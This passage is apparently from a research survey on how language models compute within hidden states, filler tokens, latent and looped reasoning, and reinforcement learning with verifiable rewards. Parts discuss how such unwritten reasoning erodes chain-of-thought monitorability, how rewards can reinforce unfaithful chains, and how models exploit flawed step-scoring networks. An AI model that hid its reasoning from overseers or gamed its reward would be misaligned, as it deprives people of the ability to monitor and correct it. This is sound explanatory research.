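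Merin then tested the conclusion of Kudo and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B without probes, starting with direct answers. If the model works out B while reading and carries it to the answer, its value must pass through the five positions in between. Merin replaced all the hidden states at those positions with states from a problem with a different B. The answer changed to fit the new B in only 0.2 to 0.3% of cases, compared with 88 to 90% when Merin replaced the states at one of the digits that B is computed from. The model therefore seems to go back to the original digits late in the process instead of carrying a finished B. A variant of the test gave 8%, so the positions in between may carry a weak trace of the answer, or of B combined with other numbers.

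When the model writes a chain of thought, Merin's method shows that it uses B after writing it. In a shorter format, replacing the part of the hidden state that represents B at the written digit changed A, four tokens later, in 81% of cases. The method can't determine whether the model already has B before writing it.

### Copying one hidden state into a direct answer

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used GSM8K problems, which are closer to ordinary use than strings of equations. They first had a model solve each problem with a chain of thought and stored the hidden states. Then they gave it the same problem with the instruction to write only the final number. At the last position of this prompt, they replaced one layer's hidden state with the same layer's state from a single position in the chain, and let the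 model continue.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | At least one patch leads to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.8% | 89.2% | 99.7% |

The last column suggests that nearly every chain contains the solution somewhere in its hidden states, even if the chain ends in a wrong answer, though "at least one patch" is a lenient measure. The experiment tested every token of the chain in every second layer, or about 2,400 attempts per problem for a 150-token chain in Llama 3.1 8B. If each attempt had an independent chance of only 1 in 500, more than 99% of problems would still have at least one success. The actual success rates were much higher, at 18 to 33% depending on the layer, but most patches still failed. When the original chain had ended in a wrong answer, the median share of successful patches was 8%.

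The model could also write up to 400 tokens after the patch, enough to solve the problem from scratch instead of following the instruction. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but 10.8% of the time when it gave only a final answer, close to the 8.7% without any patch. A successful patch may therefore have passed on the beginning of a solution, or just a tendency to reason step by step, rather than the answer.

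The sources of the successful states support the same conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, states from verbs worked in 41.8% of attempts, compared with 19.2% for states from the results of calculations. States from the first quarter of the chain worked in 33.6% of attempts and those from the last quarter in 22.0%, even though most of the results come before the last quarter. Late states worked better only when the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, and even then, finding enough that worked required searching at least 50 combinations of position and layer.

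As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each hidden state with a random vector of the same length. Of these random patches, 20.7% still led to the right answer, so most of the effect depends on what the hidden state contains. But that is still an average of about 130 successful random patches per problem. If these successes are spread over most of the problems, random vectors would also score highly on the at-least-one measure. A stricter control would use hidden states from the chain for a different problem, which could pass on a tendency to reason but not the solution.

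### Comparison with human working memory

In psychology, working memory is the system that keeps a small amount of information available while a person thinks. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed the best-known model of it in 1974. As Baddeley (2021) explains in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, the model had three components: a central executive that controls attention, a temporary store for speech sounds, and another for visual and spatial information. Baddeley later added an episodic buffer to combine information from several sources. Someone working out 23 × 4 in their head might silently repeat "eighty" in the speech store while multiplying 3 by 4.

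Human working memory has a small capacity. George Miller's classic estimate was about seven items. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* cites Nelson Cowan's lower figure of 4 ± 1, which applies when people can do little to group the items or draw on long-term memory. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, in many models the limit comes from attention, which can keep only a few units active, while Baddeley attributes it to working memory's separate stores.

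A chain of thought can hold thousands of numbers without losing any, but the model may retrieve the wrong one. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models long lists that repeatedly updated the values of 46 categories. "Visual art", for example, might be "Pollock" at first and "seascape" later. The models had to report the latest value for each category. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates, and the wrong answers were mostly outdated values.

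*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested 39 models on recalling the first value as well as the latest. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. People usually show the opposite pattern, since new information disrupts their memory of old information more than the reverse. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 recalled the first value perfectly even with 300 values, but ranked 35th on the latest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recalled both almost equally well.

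These results come from models released by 2025. The tests used lists in the prompt, so they don't measure how well models retrieve information from their own chains of thought. A model can avoid much of the interference by writing out the complete current state at each step, as in the table of swaps, because the latest values then stay together at the end of the text.

People and models make similar kinds of errors. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found that people who misremember a word from a list usually give another word from the same list, and very rarely one that wasn't on it. Oberauer attributes this to capacity limiting the temporary links between items and their places more than memory of the items themselves. In the experiment by Chattaraj and Raj, 56% of the models' errors on the latest value were other values from the same category, and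 well under 1% were invented.

The human speech store loses an item after about two seconds unless the person silently repeats it, according to *The role of consciousness in the phonological loop*. A token that a language model has written, however, stays fully available as long as the software keeps it in the model's input.

This permanence is a drawback when a value is outdated or wrong, because a model can only add to its chain. A model that has written 3 + 4 = 6 can't erase the 6 the way a program would overwrite a variable. It has to write a correction further down, and every later pass must then give the correction more weight than the error. Wang and Sun cite evidence that people can detach an outdated value from its label before they store a new one, but telling the models to forget the earlier values barely improved their accuracy.

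Executive control is harder to compare between human working memory and language models. In *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024) regard its nature as the main question for future research. A standard language model has no separate component for control. The same trained weights determine which earlier positions the model attends to and which token it writes next.

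### In what sense this memory is internal

Pan and colleagues call the written steps an external memory, and *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes a chain of thought as hidden computation turned into a public sequence of tokens that later passes can reuse. The text is outside the network, so anyone with access can read or change it, as Zhu and colleagues did with the carry, and the model continues from the altered version. The chain is internal only in the sense that the model writes it for its own later use while answering, without a database, a tool or another person.

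The cached hidden states are internal in a stricter sense, because they never appear as text, but the software can rebuild them from the text at any time. Levy and colleagues therefore consider even the word "scratchpad" misleading, because people use notes to supplement the memory in their heads, while a language model carries over only the tokens from one pass to the next. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) reserves the term "working memory" for an internal workspace and trains models to use one made of fixed blocks of special tokens instead of written steps.

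## What models can compute without writing steps

A model that must answer immediately can't write down intermediate results and feed them back into its first layer. It still runs all its layers at every position in the text. Researchers have tried to get more computation from these layers without readable steps, either by adding tokens that carry no information or by changing the network so that its layers run several times.

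### Filler tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, contain no information about the problem. Each dot has its own hidden state in every layer, so a hundred dots give the network a hundred more places to compute. Because the dots are all fixed in advance, the network can process them in one parallel pass. Results at the dots can still only move up through the layers, so the dots don't lengthen the longest path through the network, and the model stays within TC⁰.

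Filler text, such as a row of dots, can still help with work that splits into independent parts. To add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, a model has to look up 74 and 6 and then add them. It can do both lookups at once, at different dots, and add the results in a later layer. The dots have to come after the question, since a position can only attend to earlier text.

In an early test, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that replacing chains of thought with dots did not improve accuracy. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) then showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that transformers can make use of the dots. They trained small transformers on tasks such as deciding whether a list contains three numbers with a given sum, where a network can check every triple separately. The networks learned to use the dots only if their training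 also included written chains whose steps could run in parallel. In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2024) added a special pause token during pretraining and improved results on several benchmarks. Adding it only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

Greenblatt (2025) found in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that more recent models use filler without any such training. Greenblatt collected 907 fairly easy competition problems, put ten solved examples in the prompt and made the model start its response with "Answer:". Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems, and 51% when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer. Dots and placeholder Latin text worked about as well, and so did stating the problem five times. The gain is much too large to be chance, but written reasoning helps far more. The same model solved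 90.6% of the problems when it had 12,000 tokens for reasoning.

Opus 4.5 could answer 80 to 90% of problems from MATH and past AIME contests without writing out its reasoning, regardless of their difficulty. It had probably seen many of them in training, because its success rate should be lower on harder problems if it were working out the answers. Greenblatt therefore needed new problems.

On a second set, made of generated expressions with five to seven arithmetic operations, Greenblatt compared more models.

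| Model | Problem once, no filler | With counting to 100 | Problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024. Repeating the problem was generally more reliable than adding filler, probably because the model can use the whole first copy when it processes each word of the second, including the parts that come later in the problem. Filler sharply reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in these tests. In a later study by Greenblatt, however, it nearly doubled the same model's accuracy, from 18% to 34%, on questions that require three linked facts. Both of the 2025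 problem sets involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt leaves open whether filler helps with anything else.

### Reading values at the dots

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined the hidden states at filler positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Each of its four tasks requires the model to find at least one intermediate value that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

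| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | See below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

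The equations define variables with meaningless names. In one problem, bec is 50, cad is 2 × bec - 21, and the question asks for 2 × cad - 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, while ignoring irrelevant variables. Kimi K2 received slightly easier versions. Filler helped most on this task, even though the steps have to happen in order and filler adds no serial depth. DeepSeek V3's 61 layers are probably enough for four small steps, so its direct answers may have failed because the steps were unreliable. The extra positions from filler could make them more reliable.

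Brauer and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to see what the model represented at each dot. The method takes a hidden state from a middle layer and applies the component that normally turns the last layer's output into token scores. If the highest-scoring number at some dot is 74, the hidden state there probably represents 74.

When the task was to add two facts, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still visible but the sum was missing, so the model had found the facts but failed to add them. The attention pattern was consistent with this. In DeepSeek V3's 40th layer, the position that produces the answer gave 15.8% of its attention to the question when there was no filler. With filler, it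 gave only 3 or 4% to the question and 13 to 18% to the dots, which in turn attended to the question.

To check that these values affect the answer, Brauer and colleagues also transplanted parts of the key-value cache. They took two problems that added the same number to different facts, and copied the keys and values at the filler positions from the first problem (the donor) into the run on the second. They left the rest of the second run unchanged, including the question. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

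In the systems of equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but the model gave the donor's answer in only 6%. More often it gave some other number. This would be expected if the answer depends on both the dots and the original question, which was still in the cache and now contradicted the dots.

A finer test used pairs of sums with 50 dots, where each sum added two facts and only the first fact differed within a pair. Copying all the filler positions moved the donor's answer up by 70 places. Copying only the 12 positions where the lens could read the first number moved it up by 65, while copying the other 41 moved it up by only 12. This is good evidence that DeepSeek V3, the model in these transplants, uses the values at the positions where they appear.

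Brauer and colleagues then tried to recover the values without knowing them in advance. Software combined the lens readings from all the dots into a list of 50 tokens, and another language model used it to guess the numbers or names involved. On problems the tested models had answered correctly, its top two guesses included the right values in 82 to 94% of cases. Some of this accuracy came from context. For DeepSeek V3's sums of two facts, accuracy fell from 82% to 36% when the list contained only numbers, because the guessing model could no longer use fragments of the elements' names. The equations have no such context, and the value of the middle variable was among the top two numbers in 82% of cases without any help.

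### How filler differs from a written chain

Brauer and colleagues applied the same lens to 500 systems of equations in three formats. With no filler, the intermediate values all appeared at the answer position, with early steps in lower layers and late steps in higher ones. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The filler computation thus looks like the computation for a direct answer spread over more positions, although this comparison was made by eye on a single task.

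When a model writes 79 as a token, the number is fed back in at the first layer, so every layer can use it in the next step. If the model writes a filler dot instead, its hidden state may not represent 79 until layer 35, and only the layers after that can double it. Writing a number also commits the model to one value, whereas the hidden state at a dot can represent several candidates at once.

Filler can also help when the model, rather than the researcher, writes it. When instructed to generate its own filler, Kimi K2.5, a reasoning-trained model, did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting numbers.

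### Gains that extra computation doesn't explain

If filler only gave the network more room, its content shouldn't matter much. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, including digits of pi, animal names and random tokens, and compared 13 models using counting numbers as filler. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, evaluating arithmetic expressions like Greenblatt's, and counting the variables in a piece of code.

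Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on expressions and 10 on multiplication. Its gain on expressions closely matches Greenblatt's result, and almost every kind of filler helped it. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication and nothing on expressions, while GLM-5 had no significant gain on either. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to gain 30 points on expressions, but it often wrote out reasoning despite the instructions. The researchers discarded those responses, which probably left easier problems.

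With Qwen3-235B, the best choice of filler depended on how many solved examples the prompt contained. The kinds that reduced multiplication accuracy most with no examples helped most with five or ten. A larger Qwen model reached 90.6% accuracy on multiplication with ten solved examples, but adding animal names as filler reduced this to nearly zero. The model produced very long text instead of short answers. Some filler evidently cues the model to give a different kind of response.

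To find the source of the gains in Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues compared two kinds of filler on a task of counting variables. Animal names helped a lot, and Fibonacci numbers helped little. Copying hidden states from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers recovered over 90% of the difference when the states came from any one of the first 30 or so layers. Copying from layers above 70 made results slightly worse, and copying at a single position was never enough. The useful signal therefore starts in the early layers and is spread across the whole filler, but it could be steering later layers rather than carrying a partial result.

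Their most informative test blocked attention from the filler to all earlier text, including the question. Given no solved examples, Qwen3-235B got 57.3% of the multiplications right without filler. Adding counting numbers as filler raised this to 60.9%, or 60.7% with attention blocked. In a second run, accuracy was 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with ordinary filler and 48.8% with blocked filler. Blocked filler can't do any part of the multiplication asked for, because it has no access to the question. It may help by moving the answer further from the question or by changing how the final position divides its attention.

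This doesn't contradict the transplants in DeepSeek V3, which showed that the dots held values from the problem. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the gain in Qwen was small. In Opus 4.5, the word "pause" raised multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points when placed after the question but by only 1.6 points when placed before it, as we would expect if most of the gain came from the model working on the question. But a higher score with filler isn't enough to show that a model computed anything at the filler positions, and showing that requires intervening on the hidden states.

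Training Qwen3-235B to benefit from filler, whether by imitation of examples or by reinforcement learning, produced no gain that lasted into testing. Reinforcement learning did make the model much more likely to produce particular words.

### Feeding hidden states back as input

Latent reasoning adds computation in hidden states without turning them into text. Filler is a weak form of it because it only widens a single pass. Other methods also add depth, most directly by skipping the step in which the model picks a token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) did this with Coconut ("chain of continuous thought") in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*.

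1. The model reads the question and a marker that opens the latent phase.
2. At the last position, the top layer produces a hidden state. Coconut uses this vector itself, and not a token chosen from it, as the input for the next position.
3. The next pass starts at the first layer with this vector, attends to the earlier positions through the cache, and produces another hidden state, which again becomes input.
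4. After a set number of such steps, a second marker ends the latent phase, and the model writes its answer.

With k latent steps, information can go through all the layers k + 1 times. The same number of written tokens would allow the same depth but pass on far less information. In the egg problem, the first vector might replace the written step "16 - 3 - 4 = 9" without containing an explicit 9.

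A model can't use latent vectors without training, because it has only received the vectors of ordinary tokens as input. Hao and colleagues began with written chains, then replaced the first written step with latent steps, then the first two, and so on. The model learned only from its predictions of the remaining text. This training is slow because each latent vector exists only once the previous pass has finished, whereas the tokens of a written chain are all known beforehand and can be processed in parallel.

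On GSM8K, Coconut did better than direct answers but worse than written chains. It beat written chains on a set of logic puzzles that require a search through many possible deductions. Hao and colleagues attribute this to a vector's ability to represent several possible next steps at once, which lets the model put off the choice it would have to make in a written step.

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) had similarly removed written steps gradually during training, but put nothing in their place. Their best model scored over 50% on GSM8K without writing any steps. With suitable training, a model can therefore do part of the reasoning for grade-school problems within the layers of a single forward pass.

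The input to the network's first layer determines how much the memory blocks in the 2026 paper on unlocking working memory can add. If the input is the same special tokens every time, a block provides storage and parallel computation, as filler tokens do in a model trained to use them. The blocks add serial depth only if the results of one are fed back into the first layer for the next.

### Looped layers

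A looped network sends each token through some of its layers more than once before it predicts the next token. If p layers come before the loop, c layers form the loop and q layers follow it, then r rounds give

layers in sequence = p + r × c + q

but the network needs weights for only p + c + q layers. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, runs its 22 layers twice, so every token passes through 44. If Llama 3.1 405B looped 100 of its 126 layers four times, its depth would be 426 layers.

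Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model that runs in a loop, and the user can set the number of rounds each time it runs. It spends more computation on a hard question by running more rounds, whereas a reasoning model would write more tokens. It needs no special training data, such as the written chains that Coconut starts from. The model has 3.5 billion parameters. It was trained with an average of 32 rounds and still worked with 64.

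Coconut passes the top hidden state of one position to the bottom of the next, so depth grows with every latent step. A loop, by contrast, normally stays within one position, and each round has its own part of the cache, so the depth between two written tokens can't exceed the figure from the formula. If the rounds shared one cache, the last round's result at one position could enter the first round at the next, and this limit would no longer hold.

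More rounds do not always help. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) includes a literature survey by Anthropic's model Claude Fable. In one study it lists, ordinary looped networks got worse between three and six rounds and failed completely at nine. Ouro, a later looped model, used four rounds, and the largest published one, the 20-billion-parameter Loopie, used two. For the same amount of computation, adding parameters has usually helped more than adding rounds.

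### Testing whether latent steps carry the reasoning

A better score doesn't prove that the latent vectors contain intermediate results, just as it doesn't for dots. As a control, Hao and colleagues kept Coconut's gradual training but replaced the fed-back vectors with a fixed pause token. This version did nearly as well as Coconut on the logic puzzles. On GSM8K it did clearly worse than Coconut, though still better than a model trained only on direct answers. So most of the benefit on the puzzles came from the training schedule, not from returning hidden states to the first layer. The GSM8K result is better evidence that the vectors themselves contribute.

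*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) pushed the hidden states at particular positions in a chosen direction. This had little effect on Coconut's latent steps and much more on written chains. Coconut models also relied heavily on shortcuts in the training data, such as which answer option tended to be correct. The paper concludes that the latent steps act mostly as placeholders.

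That conclusion may be too strong. Disturbing a vector can leave the answer unchanged because the vector holds nothing useful, because the same information is available in other vectors or in the question, or because the network ignores changes in that direction. Transplanting a vector from a matched problem, as in the experiments with dots, is a more specific test because researchers can predict which wrong answer should appear.

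Looped models have a similar problem. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tracked intermediate and final results through the rounds of Geiping and colleagues' model and found little sign of a readable sequence of steps. Adding rounds improved the model's arithmetic only slightly, and it stayed far behind models that wrote out their steps. The study only read hidden states and didn't intervene on them, so it can't rule out that the model represents its steps in a form this method doesn't show. It does show that giving a network more depth isn't enough to make it use that depth for step-by-step work.

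### Latent and written steps in theory

Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain-of-Thought and Latent Thought*, proved that each method has an advantage. A looped network updates all positions in parallel on each loop, whereas a written chain grows one token at a time. To track a thousand swaps of items in a row, a network that does one round of merging per loop needs ten loops, while writing out the row after each swap takes 5,000 tokens.

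Randomness gives written chains an advantage over the looped networks in the proof, which always give the same result for the same input. When the software draws tokens at random, a model can try different solutions in different runs and estimate a quantity that would take too long to calculate exactly, such as the number of solutions to a puzzle.

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied how Coconut can solve reachability, the problem of whether a path connects two nodes in a network. They constructed a two-layer transformer whose latent vector is a mixture of all the nodes it has reached so far. Each latent step follows every outgoing connection from these nodes. The number of steps equals the length of the longest shortest path between any two nodes, which may be small even in a network with many nodes. The best general method they knew of for written chains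 needs a number of tokens that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

The latent method takes fewer steps but needs a wider hidden state. The construction gives each node its own direction in that state, so the vector must widen as the graph grows. The comparison is also with a known method for written chains, not with a proven minimum. Like the theorems on written chains, the construction shows only that suitable weights exist, and the experiments with Coconut suggest that training may find a shortcut instead.

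### Direct answers are getting better

Even without filler or a new architecture, models have become better at answering directly. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, found that ability without a chain of thought rises as pretraining improves. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a network learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Developers measure its success by perplexity:

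log-perplexity = -(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t given all earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens in a test text the model has not trained on. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI companies should use this measure to compare their models, and publishes OpenAI's own figures.

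Progress on next-token prediction has accelerated. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed Pachocki's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, the newer rate means the typical probability a model assigns to the correct token grows by about 17% a year, up from 2%.

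Perplexity is plausibly linked to how well a model answers without writing steps, because text often states a result without the working. To predict the number after "8493 × 7 =", a network has to calculate it within one pass. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports a strong correlation between a model's perplexity after pretraining and its later ability to reason without a chain of thought. Models with lower perplexity also tend to differ in size, depth and training data, so the correlation doesn't show which of these matters most. Wang and colleagues found that some architectural changes also improve unwritten reasoning.

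In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, with reasoning switched off and no filler, GPT-5.2 solved 23% of the arithmetic expressions and 33% of the four-digit multiplications, while GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% and 98.5%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers couldn't force either model to begin with its answer and discarded responses that contained reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) likewise reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

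Architecture may now be adding to the trend. According to the news site The Information, GPT-6 Astra uses looped layers in a design similar to that of Geiping and colleagues. OpenAI has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would allow only a few rounds through the loop. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* offers a guess of three or four. Greenblatt points out that OpenAI's statement describes the current setting and doesn't exclude a higher one. If Astra can make good use of more rounds, perhaps after a little extra training, OpenAI could increase its depth without building a new model, whereas the number of layers in a conventional network is fixed before pretraining begins.

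## How reinforcement learning trains models to reason at length

Written steps help a model only if they lead to the right answer. Solutions written by people are an imperfect guide because they often leave out checks and false starts. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own chains of thought, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

### The training loop

Training uses problems whose answers a program can check, and repeats four steps.

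1. The current model writes several complete solutions to each problem. They differ because the software draws the tokens at random.
2. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer. A right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one 0.
3. An update to the weights makes the tokens of successful chains more likely and those of failed chains less likely.
4. The updated model writes solutions to the next batch of problems.

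This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that Raschka traces to the 2024 paper *Tülu 3*. Its forerunner was STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes STaR as training a model on its own reasoning after filtering for right answers. STaR learns only from successes, whereas RLVR also makes failed chains less likely.

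The automatic check limits which problems are suitable. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, reports that the training set included 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 17,000 programming contest problems and 15,000 logic problems. For code, the checking program runs a set of tests. Even when an answer can be checked, a model can get the reward by guessing, which works a quarter of the time on a question with four options.

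### From rewards to updates

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each chain with the others written for the same problem. If a group of G chains has rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of chain i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ - group mean) / group standard deviation

If a model solves a problem in 2 of 8 attempts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct chain gets an advantage of (1 - 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 - 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ -0.58. The table applies the same formula to other groups of eight.

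| Correct chains out of 8 | Advantage of each correct chain | Advantage of each wrong chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | -0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | -0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | -1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | -2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

A rare success thus has a large effect on the weights, and so does a rare failure. Every token in a chain gets the same advantage as the chain as a whole. For each chain, the update tries to increase the quantity

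min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 - ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) - βD

Here ρᵢ is the chain's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 - ε and 1 + ε, so making a successful chain more likely brings no further gain once the ratio exceeds 1 + ε. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the weight of that distance.

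An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates advantages with a second network, usually about as large as the model itself. This network must predict the final reward from an unfinished chain, which is difficult when the model may later abandon what it has written. GRPO uses the group mean instead, so it doesn't have to train or run that network. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting and nearly as well after careful tuning.

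If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so software adds a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls these zero-advantage groups, because their rewards contribute nothing to the update. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, all 16 attempts in a group will fail about 85% of the time. Most of the learning therefore comes from problems the model already solves sometimes.

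### The R1-Zero experiment

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to test how far this loop could go without any solutions to imitate. They started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions and 16 chains per question, or 512 chains. The rewards for a right answer and for the correct format had equal weight.

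Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, accuracy soon reached 90 to 95% on the easier problems, while on the hardest of the five difficulty levels it rose from about 55% to about 90% over the whole run.

The chains grew steadily longer, although the reward didn't depend on length. If the longer chains in a group succeed more often, the update makes the model more likely to continue a chain instead of ending it. Checking and backtracking also became more common, as the next section describes. DeepSeek initially limited chains to 32,768 tokens. When it doubled this limit at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped.

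*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) shows the effect of the limit more closely in a 7-billion-parameter model first trained by imitation. Under a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the model had to compress its reasoning, and its accuracy fell before recovering. After the limit rose to 16,000, average length increased from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2024 increased from 55% to 62%. The timing suggests that the old limit had held back both length and accuracy.

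R1-Zero's base model may have seen AIME 2024 problems in training, because the exam took place before data collection ended in July 2024. DeepSeek removed text that shared ten-token sequences with test questions, but acknowledges that paraphrases could have remained. Exposure to these problems is unlikely to explain most of the gain, since the finished R1 model also solved 75% of the problems from AIME 2025, which took place after data collection ended.

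The base model's pretraining data also included plenty of reasoning, in mathematics, code and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out the influence of those answers, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions. But two of DeepSeek's early attempts with small models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, failed. As their chains grew longer, the models repeated themselves and got no better at AIME. The method evidently needs a base model that can already produce some useful chains.

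### What the reward leaves open

The reward depends only on the final answer, so the steps can take any form that leads to it. In the egg problem, a chain that ends in 18 earns the full reward even if it contains the pointless line 3 + 4 + 16 = 23. If two chains in the group succeed, every token of that line gets the same +1.73 as the subtraction that solved the problem.

Over many groups, the effects of irrelevant steps tend to cancel out, because a step that appears equally often in right and wrong chains gets positive and negative advantages that average zero. Training makes steps more likely if they help the model reach the right answer and less likely if they lead to a wrong one. But because this selects steps for their effect on the answer, it can reinforce a step that is invalid, unreadable or not an accurate account of the model's reasons. The section on disclosure covers what this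 means for faithfulness.

R1-Zero's chains were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. So DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand chains that people and another model had rewritten in a conversational style, and later rewarded chains for the share of their words in the intended language. The language reward slightly reduced performance in a test on a smaller model. R1's chains use "I" more often than R1-Zero's. In the supplement, DeepSeek attributes this vivid style mainly to its own design choices and warns that it may lead users to trust the model too much.

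DeepSeek also tried scoring individual reasoning steps but gave this up because a step is hard to define in general reasoning and hard to judge automatically, and because a model can learn to exploit flaws in the network that assigns the scores. Rewarding only the answer avoids these problems, but it gives the same reward to sound reasoning and to flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

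### New ability or better reliability?

R1-Zero's gain could mean that training taught the model new ways to solve problems, or that it made the model more consistent at what it could already do. To separate the two, researchers measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

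1 - (1 - p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in only 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training can therefore raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 3.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

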